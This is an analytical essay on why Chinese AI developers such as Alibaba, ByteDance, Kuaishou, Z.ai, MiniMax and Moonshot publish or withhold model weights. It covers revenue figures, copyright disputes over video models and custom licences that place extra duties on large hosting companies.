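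Kling's revenue grew quickly through the first half of 2026. *China's Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* (Lv, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Kuaishou expected $140 million for the year, more than double its original target. In the first quarter of 2026, Kling took in 650 million yuan. Second-quarter revenue was more than 850 million yuan (about $125 million), over three times as much as a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). That was only about 2.4% of Kuaishou's total revenue.

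Kuaishou plans to list Kling separately on the stock market. The Standard's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI for Hong Kong IPO* reported in May that Kuaishou wanted a valuation of $20 billion for Kling, based on a forecast that its annual recurring revenue could grow from $500 million to $1.3 billion in early 2027. In July investors agreed to put in $2.8 billion at a lower valuation of about $15 billion before the new money, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). They included Tencent, the search company Baidu, and Alibaba, which makes a competing video model. Jiang (2026), in *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*, reported that state investment funds and entertainment companies also took part. By October Kling had chosen banks for a Hong Kong listing that could raise at least $1 billion, as early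 as 2027. TechNode was relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, and the plans could change.

The $1.3 billion forecast looks ambitious. Kling's second-quarter revenue works out at roughly $500 million a year, no more than the rate it had already reached in April, and brokers expected the third quarter to be flat, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. The same column put Seedance's penetration of the short-drama industry at nearly 95%. Kuaishou made a net loss of 961 million yuan in the third quarter, when its research spending rose 42%. But its chief executive said sales picked up after the full launch of Kling 4.0 in mid-October, on an earnings call covered by 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026). The company opened that model's API to customers worldwide on 28 October.

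Kuaishou has good reason to keep Kling closed with a listing coming up. The valuation depends on recurring revenue, and investors would probably worry if other companies could host the same model for less.

### Hollywood's complaints and ByteDance's response

Within days of Seedance 2.0's launch, people were posting clips of famous film and television characters. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop infringing their copyright. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the studios' trade group, sent its own letter on 20 February, giving ByteDance a week to say in writing what it had done about the problem. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that this was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company.

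The MPA complained about the clips themselves, including some of SpongeBob SquarePants and a recreated scene from *Stranger Things*. It also alleged that ByteDance had used copyrighted material to train the model, according to *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (Sunil, 2026).

ByteDance answered that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. By the time it put the model on CapCut, it was blocking input images that showed real faces or copyrighted characters. On 17 August it signed an agreement with the MPA covering Seedance and its image generator, Seedream. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces statements in which both sides praise the progress made in Seedance 2.5 and commit to further progress. Neither side explains in these statements how the safeguards work or how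 often they fail.

ByteDance could respond this way because the model ran on its own servers. A hosted service can check a request before the model receives it, check the finished clip before the customer sees it, and quickly tighten both checks. A person running downloaded weights can leave the checks out. If ByteDance had published Seedance 2.0 in February, its promises in August would have had no effect on the copies already downloaded.

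Control of outputs is a real reason to keep a video model hosted. It can't be ByteDance's original reason, since Seedance was closed before the studios complained, and ByteDance hasn't given it as a reason. Hosting is also only a partial defence, because it didn't prevent the clips people made in the first week and does nothing about complaints over training. In October, MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that a lawsuit could go ahead over claims that ByteDance took YouTube videos to train MagicVideo, an older model.

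### Alibaba's Wan models went from open to closed

Alibaba's Wan is a Chinese video model that did go from open to closed. Alibaba published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 with full weights under Apache 2.0, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). In September 2025 it launched Wan 2.5 only through its API, and it did the same with versions 2.6 and 2.7. More than 100 developers backed a GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights, but Alibaba still hadn't released them by April 2026.

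Alibaba launched Wan 2.5 in the same month as the closed Qwen3-Max, half a year before reporters noticed a change of course. The timing suggests that it made one decision for video and text together, or at least reached the same conclusion about both. But it treated video users worse, since they had to make do with Wan 2.2 or other people's modified versions of it, while text users could still download other new Qwen models.

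### MiniMax publishes H3, with exceptions

MiniMax showed in the summer of 2026 that a developer could publish a video model close to the best available. Artificial Analysis ranked its H3 model first for editing video, second for making video from text and third for making it from an image. H3 was the first open model to top one of these rankings, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. It accepts as many images, video clips and audio clips as Seedance 2.0 and also makes clips of up to 15 seconds.

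The Decoder reported that ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on the same day as H3, which would be 31 July. But MiniMax told the *Global Times* that it had released and open-sourced H3 on Monday 3 August (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Either way, Seedance 2.5 was so new that the rankings probably didn't include it yet, so they can't show that H3 was better than ByteDance's latest model.

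The weights are on Hugging Face, but MiniMax kept back parts of the product it sells. One part produces 2K video, and without it a copy running at home in ComfyUI, a free program popular with hobbyists, is limited to 768p. Another rewrites the user's request and reference material in a form the model handles well. Users have to do this themselves, using MiniMax's written guides.

Businesses may use H3 commercially only if their revenue is under $20 million, the same limit as in the licence for MiniMax's M3 language model. The H3 licence also excludes people in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, who must apply for a separate licence. One question in MiniMax's Q&A on the model's page is worded as if the licence were "limited to" those four places, but the answers make clear that it excludes them.

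MiniMax attributed the exclusion of the United States to its copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios, and the exclusion of the other three places to unsettled rules on AI-generated video. It still offers the H3 API worldwide, including in the excluded places, and openly argues that it can enforce protections for minors and copyright holders on its own servers. ByteDance has never made this argument. MiniMax describes the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". It also promised to announce any changes to the licence instead of making "silent updates", which had angered users of M2.

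One user on the page complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 as open weights without mentioning that much of the open-model community couldn't legally use it. Another pointed out that nothing stops people in those countries from downloading the files, so only companies worried about the legal risk would obey. The application form asked for a company name, which a hobbyist doesn't have. Someone who seems to be MiniMax's Ryan Lee told one user that anyone who applied would get access automatically. If so, MiniMax can't be doing much of the careful safeguard review it described.

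### Is video different from text?

MiniMax is the best comparison, because it published a language model, M3, and a video model, H3, two months apart. Both licences favour businesses with less than $20 million in revenue, but only the video model's licence excludes four large markets. A small American start-up that already sells a product built on M3 therefore has to apply for a licence before it can sell one built on H3. In its answers, MiniMax contrasts the regulation of video generators with that of text and code models.

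Model size may also matter. When the developer of a trillion-parameter language model publishes the weights, it mainly risks losing customers to other hosts. H3 has only 33 billion parameters, so a small production company could plausibly buy a machine that runs it and stop paying for clips. A developer that publishes a video model may therefore lose more of its ordinary customers, which is a commercial reason to stay closed, separate from copyright concerns over characters such as SpongeBob.

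Neither difference prevents a company from publishing a video model. Alibaba published Wan 2.2, and MiniMax published its model while Hollywood studios were suing it. But MiniMax was a challenger in video and could gain attention by publishing, whereas ByteDance already had most of the micro-drama market and Kuaishou was preparing to sell shares in Kling. A producer who can accept 15-second clips at 768p can now make them without paying a per-second fee. A single 30-second take still requires a service such as Seedance 2.5 or Kling 4.0.

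## The argument that Chinese developers must close to earn money

ChinaTalk's April article had one explanation for all the closed models it listed, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus to ByteDance's Seedance: "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money". Free models had won Chinese developers worldwide attention in 2025, ChinaTalk argued, but attention doesn't pay for chips. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

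1. Training the best models costs more than Chinese developers can raise from investors or the state.
2. Publishing the weights lets other companies sell the same model, which costs the developer income.
3. Keeping the flagship closed recovers that income.
4. The income is worth more than the users the developer loses.

If all this is true, the leading developers will close their flagships. ChinaTalk allowed one exception for developers a little behind the leaders, who might keep publishing their models because an open model gets attention even when few people would pay for it.

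Each premise is partly true, but for most of the developers concerned the conclusion turned out to be wrong.

### Could Chinese developers pay for training?

ChinaTalk supported the first premise by comparing Chinese and American funding. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor whose $20 million helped Alibaba get started, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state has spent hundreds of billions on chip hardware but very little on the companies that train models.

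Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now have to publish accounts. Z.ai published its accounts in the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, under its former legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and in the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax published its accounts in its own *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

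| | Z.ai, 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | $117 million |
| Research and development | 3.18 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) | $297 million |
| Loss | 4.72 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | 3.18 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | $293 million |

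The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share-based pay. This matters most for MiniMax, which reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025. According to Digital Today, the loss grew because some of the company's preferred shares, which count as debt in its accounts, rose in value.

Both companies spend more than twice as much on research as they take in, so they can't pay for training out of sales. For comparison, OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Reuters.

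But the developers could raise money to cover their losses. Z.ai's listing brought in HK$5.0 billion before costs, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026). That is about 4.4 billion yuan, enough to cover a little over a year of losses at the 2026 rate. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, more than at the start of the year, and could keep losing money at the same rate for about two years. DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first funding round in June. Investors also didn't seem to expect quick profits. Mo and Baptista, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, cited a note by J.P. Morgan analysts, who expected Z.ai to make an adjusted profit by 2028.

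ChinaTalk also overestimated how much the developers would need. Its estimate was based on American spending of tens of billions of dollars on data centres that draw a gigawatt of power. Z.ai spent $317 million on research in the first half of 2026 and in June released GLM-5.2, which ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index. Chinese developers have built models close to the American ones without matching American budgets, which they can't afford to do.

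### How other companies undercut a developer

The second premise is the best supported. Z.ai boasted that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had officially integrated GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release. All three run cloud businesses that compete with Z.ai's API.

To see how a rival host can charge less, suppose that Heron, the invented developer from the first section, spent $50 million training Heron Large. Heron charges $1.00 per million tokens and spends $0.75 on the chips and electricity to process them. These figures are invented too, but the running cost is realistic, since it leaves a gross margin of 25%, close to the 24.6% that Z.ai reported for its API business in the first half of 2026. If Heron sells 200 trillion tokens, it makes $50 million after running costs, exactly enough to recover the cost of training.

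Now Heron publishes the weights under the MIT licence. Another company downloads them, runs them at the same cost of $0.75 and charges $0.85. It makes a profit of 10 cents on every million tokens because it has no training bill to pay. Heron can keep its price and lose customers, or match the lower price and earn less on each sale:

| What happens | Heron's price | Tokens Heron sells | Left to pay for training |
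|---|---|---|---|
| Heron keeps the model closed | $1.00 | 200 trillion | $50 million |
| Heron publishes, keeps its price and loses half its customers | $1.00 | 100 trillion | $25 million |
| Heron publishes and matches the rival's price | $0.85 | 200 trillion | $20 million |
| Heron publishes and matches a rival with cheaper chips | $0.75 | 200 trillion | Nothing |

In the last row, the rival has newer chips and can run the model for $0.65, so it makes a profit at a price that leaves Heron no profit. A large cloud company might charge even less and accept a loss on the model to win a customer for its other services.

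There is real money in hosting. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* reported in October that Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. If Z.ai and MiniMax had gone on selling at their first-half rate, their combined revenue for the year would have been about $520 million. So a company that didn't train these models may be earning about twice as much as two of the companies that did. (The Fireworks figure comes from Cynthia Zhang, a venture capitalist, and some of the revenue presumably comes from other models.)

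However, Z.ai's average API price moved in the opposite direction from Heron's. It roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while Z.ai was publishing its flagships under the MIT licence. The number of tokens Z.ai processed rose more than 40-fold, and its margin improved. If other hosts had been forcing Z.ai's price down towards the cost of running the model, none of this should have happened.

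Z.ai's explanation is that demand exceeded supply. It described "computing power panic" among customers. When everybody is short of chips, a rival host has no reason to cut its price. Olivia Xu, a JP Morgan analyst quoted in China Daily (2026), thought customers were paying for quality and reliability. Both explanations are plausible and suggest that hosts compete less fiercely than in the example, at least during a shortage.

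Z.ai's figures don't fit together very well. The company also reported that its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. If the price had doubled and the cost had fallen by 80% across the whole API business, the margin would be above 90% by now. Some of the gap arises because the reported margin covers January to June, while the price figure runs to late August. But the price figure, the cost figure or both probably describe only part of the business.

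### Did closing its flagships make Alibaba more money?

Alibaba's cloud business did very well after the closed launches of April 2026. It had already been growing quickly, and it grew fastest in the quarter when Alibaba published its flagship.

| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in cloud sales to outside customers | Main new models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40% | Qwen3.5 | Published |
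| April to June | 45% | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| July to September | 64% | Qwen3.8-Max | Published in mid-August |

The growth rates are year over year. The first is from Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), the second is from the results Alibaba (2026) announced in August, and the third is from *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's report on the November results.

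Revenue from AI products doubled in six months, from 9.0 billion yuan in the first of these quarters to 17.9 billion in the third. Over the same period, the cloud unit's adjusted profit margin rose from about 9% to 14.5%.

It is hard to argue from these figures that Alibaba needed closed models to grow. They also don't show that publishing Qwen3.8-Max brought in money, because Alibaba released the weights halfway through the quarter and big customers don't change their plans in six weeks. Alibaba doesn't report Qwen sales separately, and "AI products" also covers businesses such as chip rental, so outsiders can't tell how much a closed flagship earned.

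Alibaba intended to make money from models. Even before the closed launches, its management expected Model as a Service to become the cloud unit's largest source of revenue, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Customers' token use on its platform had grown sixfold in three months.

In its results for January to March, Alibaba reported that the platform had eight times as many customers as a year earlier, and partly credited Qwen3.6-Plus. The model can have contributed little, if anything, because Alibaba counted customers as of March and didn't launch the model until 2 April.

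Alibaba's price rises of March 2026 might look like proof that closing models let it charge more, but they weren't increases in the price of Qwen. CnTechPost's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI service prices by up to 34%* (2026) lists what became more expensive from 18 April:

- Computing products, such as those using Alibaba's own Zhenwu 810E chip, went up by 5% to 34%.
- A file storage service went up by 30%.

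*Alibaba Cloud Hikes AI Computing, Storage Prices by Up to 34%* (Liao) reports that existing customers would pay the new prices only when they renewed. Alibaba attributed the increases to demand and the rising cost of hardware. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Tencent also raised its cloud prices, and that Alibaba was directing its scarce computing power to services it sells by the token.

Customers pay these prices to rent a machine, whether it runs Qwen, GLM-5 or something else, so the increases show that chips were scarce. They also show that Alibaba can profit from open models, including other companies', because many people who download one need to rent a machine to run it.

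The price of Qwen itself fell even when Alibaba closed its flagship again in November, and cached input became 70% cheaper, as Park noted.

For a start-up, closing would help but wouldn't pay for much training. Z.ai's API business made about 203 million yuan after running costs in the first half of 2026, and the company spent more than ten times that on research. If a closed GLM-5 had let Z.ai charge 50% more without losing any customers, which is very optimistic, the API business would have made about 616 million yuan, only 29% of research spending. Z.ai mainly needs far more sales. To reach the 5 billion yuan in revenue that analysts expected for 2026, it would have to sell more than four times as much in the second half as in the first.

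### What are free users worth?

Alibaba's free models are very popular. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, reported a count that Hugging Face published on 14 August. Over six months, people and machines downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Developers had also built more than 300,000 modified models on top of Qwen, according to the Qwen team.

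Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a July story from the state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated testing system may fetch the same file hundreds of times a week, while someone who uses Qwen through a hosting service never downloads it. A download also brings in no money by itself.

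Usage on OpenRouter is a better guide, since OpenRouter counts the tokens that models process. In the week of 3 to 9 August, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens on the marketplace, or about half. It was their 15th week in a row ahead of American models, and by 11 October the run had reached 24 weeks. But most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't go through OpenRouter, so this doesn't mean half of the world's AI use is Chinese.

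Hugging Face's count gives some support to the fourth premise, at least for Alibaba. Alibaba's newest top models were closed for most of those six months, yet Qwen still had seven times as many downloads as Google's models. People mostly downloaded models that fit on their own machines, and Alibaba kept publishing those, so it could close its flagships without losing many of these users. Their value to Alibaba is harder to estimate because the company doesn't disclose how many of them become cloud customers.

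A start-up has more to lose by closing its models. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. According to Interconnected, a blog about technology and investment, so few people used it that Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later models. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of the company until programmers there started using its open models. By July 2026 the launch of Kimi K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*, publicity that would have cost Moonshot a great deal to buy as advertising.

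MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, gave a similar reason on an earnings call, saying the company would keep its open-source approach to attract outside developers. Z.ai argued in its interim results that the wide distribution it gets from open source is a "prerequisite" for feedback from real tasks. But if a customer runs GLM-5.2 through Fireworks, Z.ai doesn't see the requests. The feedback comes from people who hear about the model because it's open and then use Z.ai's own service.

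### Why a developer may need rival hosts

A developer without enough chips would have had to turn away many of the customers who bought from other hosts, contrary to the second premise's assumption that it could have made all of those sales itself.

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. It released the weights the following week anyway. Interconnected concluded that Moonshot almost surely needs other hosts to meet demand. It added that some customers would never send sensitive data to a Chinese company's servers, so Moonshot can reach them only through another company's.

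The same thing can happen to Heron. Suppose customers want 200 trillion tokens but Heron has chips for only 100 trillion. If it keeps the model closed, it makes $25 million and leaves half the demand unmet. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can serve the rest, and Heron still makes $25 million as long as it can sell all its own capacity at $1.00. Publishing costs Heron nothing and may bring it some publicity. It could even earn more by charging the hosts a fee, as Moonshot set out to do with K3's licence.

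This reply works only while chips are scarce. Once Heron has enough chips for everyone, or the other hosts have so many that they start cutting prices, the first table applies again.

### Free rivals limit the price of a closed model

The main weakness in the third premise is that closing a model stops other companies from selling it but doesn't stop customers from switching to a different one.

Suppose Heron closes its model and charges $1.20 per million tokens, while several hosts charge $0.85 for a model that is free to download and nearly as good. A small software firm using 50 million tokens a month would save only $17.50 by switching and probably won't bother. A firm using a trillion tokens a month would save $350,000 and could afford to pay someone to check whether the free model is good enough. So Heron tends to lose its largest customers first, unless its model is clearly better.

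Alibaba has had trouble staying clearly ahead. In July, when Qwen3.7-Max was still its flagship, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged a third of Fable 5's price, and within days anyone could download the weights. In November, Alibaba published Qwen4-Max's results on 16 tests, and Park found that it came first on 4. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or the open Kimi K3.1 did better on the other 12.

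A single strong open model is enough to hold down everyone else's prices. Chinese developers might earn more if they all closed their models, but then any one of them could win a lot of attention by publishing its model. If one did, the others would gain less from staying closed. They can't easily all stay closed without an agreement, and the number of companies that would have to join it is growing. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three more big companies from other parts of the Chinese tech industry were building their own language models, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

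Cynthia Zhang went further and predicted that revenue would shift from closed models to open ones. She told Yicai Global that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Genspark, an agent company, were building their own models on Chinese open ones. But the Chinese developers may not benefit. If Harvey trains its own version of an open model and runs it on rented machines, it pays the owner of the machines, and it pays the model's developer only if the licence requires a fee.

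### Why the argument fits a company with its own cloud

Alibaba closed most of its flagships, while the start-ups, which had far less money and were running at a loss, mostly published theirs. Alibaba had 521 billion yuan ($75.5 billion) in cash and liquid investments at the end of March 2026, over 160 times what Z.ai spent on research in 2025. If lack of money were the reason for closing, the start-ups should have closed their models before Alibaba did.

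Alibaba did have some reason to watch its spending, because its cloud investment was so heavy that more cash was going out than coming in. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reported that capital spending rose another 60% in the July to September quarter. But a company in that position worries about getting a return on its data centres, not about running out of money to train the next Qwen.

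The better explanation is that Alibaba can do more with a closed model than a start-up can:

- It has the machines to serve a large number of customers itself. By spring 2026 it had installed more than 100,000 of its own chips in its public cloud, besides those it buys.
- Thousands of businesses already rent its servers and storage, so it doesn't need a free flagship to introduce itself.
- It loses more when a rival cloud, such as Tencent's or ByteDance's, sells Qwen, since the customer may take the rest of its business there as well.
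- It can host other developers' open models. Alibaba profits when Z.ai publishes GLM-5, and Z.ai would have nowhere to host Qwen3.7-Max even if Alibaba published it, except on machines it needs for its own models.

Alibaba also faces less competition in China than it would abroad, because a closed Qwen mostly has to beat other Chinese models there. ChinaTalk pointed out that Chinese cloud companies are somewhat protected in their own market. Anthropic had cut off Chinese users, which it estimated cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

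ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also run big cloud businesses. ByteDance keeps its best language models closed, and ChinaTalk reported in April that Tencent and Baidu were selling their flagships only as closed services. Across these three companies and Alibaba, owning a cloud business is a much better predictor of closing models than being short of money.

Owning a cloud also gives a company a reason to publish its models. If a popular open model brings in customers who rent machines to run it, the company earns money whether the model is open or closed. Alibaba may therefore have given up less revenue than it appeared to when it released Qwen3.8-Max in August.

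### How ChinaTalk's forecast turned out

By early December 2026, the five developers of language models had released these flagships since ChinaTalk's article, or published their weights around the time it came out:

| Developer | Weights published | Still closed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen4-Max |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, M3 | None |
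| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | None |

The most recent of the published models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

ChinaTalk's forecast was right about Alibaba, apart from one model, and wrong about the other developers. Its exception for developers behind the leaders doesn't cover them, because their open models weren't behind. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed flagship in April, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each the best Chinese model, open or closed, when they came out. In each of the seven months of 2026 that Hugging Face's August report covered, the largest open model from a Chinese developer had at least 754 billion parameters.

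ChinaTalk had also written that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 wouldn't change the business facts for other developers. Z.ai and MiniMax did keep losing money after V4 came out, but they didn't respond by closing their models.

The article's evidence about Z.ai was also weak because GLM-5-Turbo was only a side product, though that was easy to miss in early April.

ChinaTalk was more accurate about politics. It predicted that the Chinese government would keep praising open source without spending billions to support it. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reported that Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai in July by pledging China's commitment to open-source models. Xinhua later listed practical measures, such as 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, but none that would pay for training a model. A state-backed fund did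 invest in DeepSeek, but as one of several investors.

A reader's comment on the article was closer to the truth than the article itself. The reader agreed about the direction of change but called the closed launches "the first blip in a long, slow transition" to a mixture of open and closed models. The reader expected this to take years, with openness remaining the default and China perhaps still producing far more open models than the United States.

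The argument could become correct later, because the replies to it depend on conditions that may change. Z.ai has said it now runs its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. If it no longer needs other hosts to meet demand, it loses sales to them each time it publishes a flagship's weights. A developer would also earn more by closing a model that was well ahead of every free one. Z.ai already sells access to GLM-5.4 while withholding its weights, although it cites safety as the reason.

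## Licences that charge large hosting companies

A developer can put its best model's weights online for everyone under a licence that requires larger hosting companies to negotiate before selling access to the model. This prevents those rivals from selling it without paying the developer. Between June and August 2026, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai each released a flagship on roughly these terms.

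| Model | Weights published | Companies with extra duties | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | June | Any business that uses it commercially in a product | Credit MiniMax and notify it, or get permission if the product earns over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | July | Model as a Service businesses with revenue over $20 million in any 12 months | Sign a separate agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Model as a Service businesses and sellers of AI work assistants, with revenue over $50 million in any 12 months | Get a separate licence |
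| GLM-5.3 | August | Model as a Service businesses with revenue over $10 billion in any 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai |

Brand and Lambert recall an earlier period when custom licences were "all the rage", and give Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as examples. Moonshot had used a custom licence since July 2025, but until K3 the company only asked very large businesses to display the model's name. Three of the four new licences have specific terms for companies that sell access to models, because those companies take sales from the developer.

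### What each licence requires

Unlike the other licences, the MiniMax Community License, which comes with M3, has no special category for hosts. It covers any commercial use "for your products or services". A business must display "Built with MiniMax M3". If the products that use the model earn $20 million a year or less, the business must also send MiniMax a single email with a prescribed subject line. Above $20 million, it needs written permission. MiniMax kept the five prohibited uses from M2.7, including military ones.

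MiniMax's Ryan Lee presented these terms as a response to complaints about M2.7. "You told us prior-approval-for-any-commercial-use was too much," Lee wrote in an X post that appears in PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*.

The licence for Kimi K3, printed in full on the model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone run, change and sell the model, as the MIT licence does, but with exceptions. The main one is that a Model as a Service business above the $20 million threshold must sign an agreement with Moonshot "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose". This applies even if the business fine-tunes the model first. The licence doesn't state a fee.

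Moonshot also kept its old rule about displaying the model's name. A product has to show the name "Kimi K3" if it earns $20 million in a month or has more than 100 million monthly users. This is separate from the hosting rule, which requires an agreement if a host's revenue passes $20 million in a year.

Alibaba set a higher threshold for Qwen3.8-Max, but its licence covers more kinds of business. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the licence applies to both hosting companies and sellers of AI work assistants once their total revenue passes $50 million. Internal use is exempt.

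Z.ai's clause for GLM-5.3 resembles Moonshot's almost word for word, with $10 billion in place of $20 million and a security review in place of a commercial agreement. It doesn't mention payment. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, but the clause requires it to do so "reasonably", and a cloud company could cite that word to object if the review took months.

### Which businesses count as Model as a Service

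Moonshot's definition covers a business that gives a third party both access to "language model inference or fine-tuning" and "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Inference means running a trained model to get answers. A company that runs Kimi on its own servers and sells API access clearly qualifies, because its customers choose the inputs.

The definition leaves out two kinds of business:

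- Products for end users are exempt if the model works only inside particular features, or inside a harness, meaning the software that steers a model through a task. A photo app that writes captions with Kimi isn't a Model as a Service business.
- Companies that merely pass requests to models hosted by others are exempt too. OpenRouter, the marketplace, seems to fit this description, but the hosts it sends requests to don't.

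noze found the same definition and the same two exclusions in the licence for GLM-5.3.

Qwen's Community License 1.0, which came with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines an AI work assistant as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office productivity. It gives two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. The definition excludes translation tools, shopping assistants, and assistants that are only one feature of a product with another main purpose. These exclusions seem to be the same as the exemptions eWeek reports for Qwen3.8-Max, which cover single-purpose and non-productivity tools.

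Some products would be hard to classify, such as an assistant that drafts contracts for lawyers. Its maker would call law a separate field, which would make it exempt. Alibaba could reply that drafting documents is among the most typical kinds of office work.

Moonshot's revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. Suppose a furniture maker with sales of $25 million a year starts selling access to Kimi for $10,000 a year. It now operates a Model as a Service business and exceeds the revenue threshold, so it needs an agreement. It then also needs one to use Kimi in the customer chat on its furniture website, because the clause covers "any commercial purpose". MiniMax's test is less strict because it counts only the revenue of products that use M3.

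Moonshot's threshold applies to "any consecutive 12 months", so a company can't wait until the end of its financial year to find out whether it has exceeded it. A growing host has to have its agreement ready before it exceeds the threshold, or stop selling the model.

### The trouble with "affiliates"

Moonshot and Z.ai both count the revenue of a company's affiliates and apply their clause if any affiliate runs a Model as a Service business. Neither licence defines "affiliate". Commercial contracts often define it as a company under common control, where control usually means owning more than half the shares, but other definitions are looser.

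The difference could matter a great deal to a small host. Suppose a cloud company with revenue of $50 billion buys a quarter of the shares in a host with revenue of $5 million. The host would need an agreement with Moonshot and a security review from Z.ai only if a quarter is enough to make the two companies affiliates.

Because it covers affiliates, the licence can also apply to companies that don't sell models. A bank could normally use Kimi K3 in its customer-service chat without an agreement. But if the bank's parent company also owns a small business that hosts models, the bank has an affiliate that runs Model as a Service. With group revenue far above $20 million, the bank would then need an agreement. The exemption for internal use wouldn't apply, because customers can see the model's answers.

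Brand and Lambert raised this problem with GLM-5.3. They noted that Z.ai issued the licence in English and Chinese, and that the Chinese term, 关联方 ("related parties"), does have a definition in Chinese law. Lawyers in Shanghai and London might therefore give their clients different advice about the same licence. A one-sentence definition would have fixed this, but neither company wrote one.

### Four companies compared

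The next table applies the licences to four invented companies, with DeepSeek's V4 and MiniMax's M2.7 as the most and least permissive cases. Each company downloads the weights and runs the model itself. None has affiliates, and the host and the assistant seller earn all their revenue from products that use the model. "Free" means the company can use the model without asking permission, provided it keeps the usual notices.

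| | Host, $30 million revenue | Workplace-assistant seller, $60 million | Bank, internal use | Cloud company, $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| GLM-5.3 | Free | Free | Free | Security review |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Free | Separate licence | Free | Separate licence |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement | Probably free | Free | Separate agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | Permission and credit | Permission and credit | Unclear | Permission and credit |
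| MiniMax M2.7 | Permission and credit | Permission and credit | Probably permission and credit | Permission and credit |

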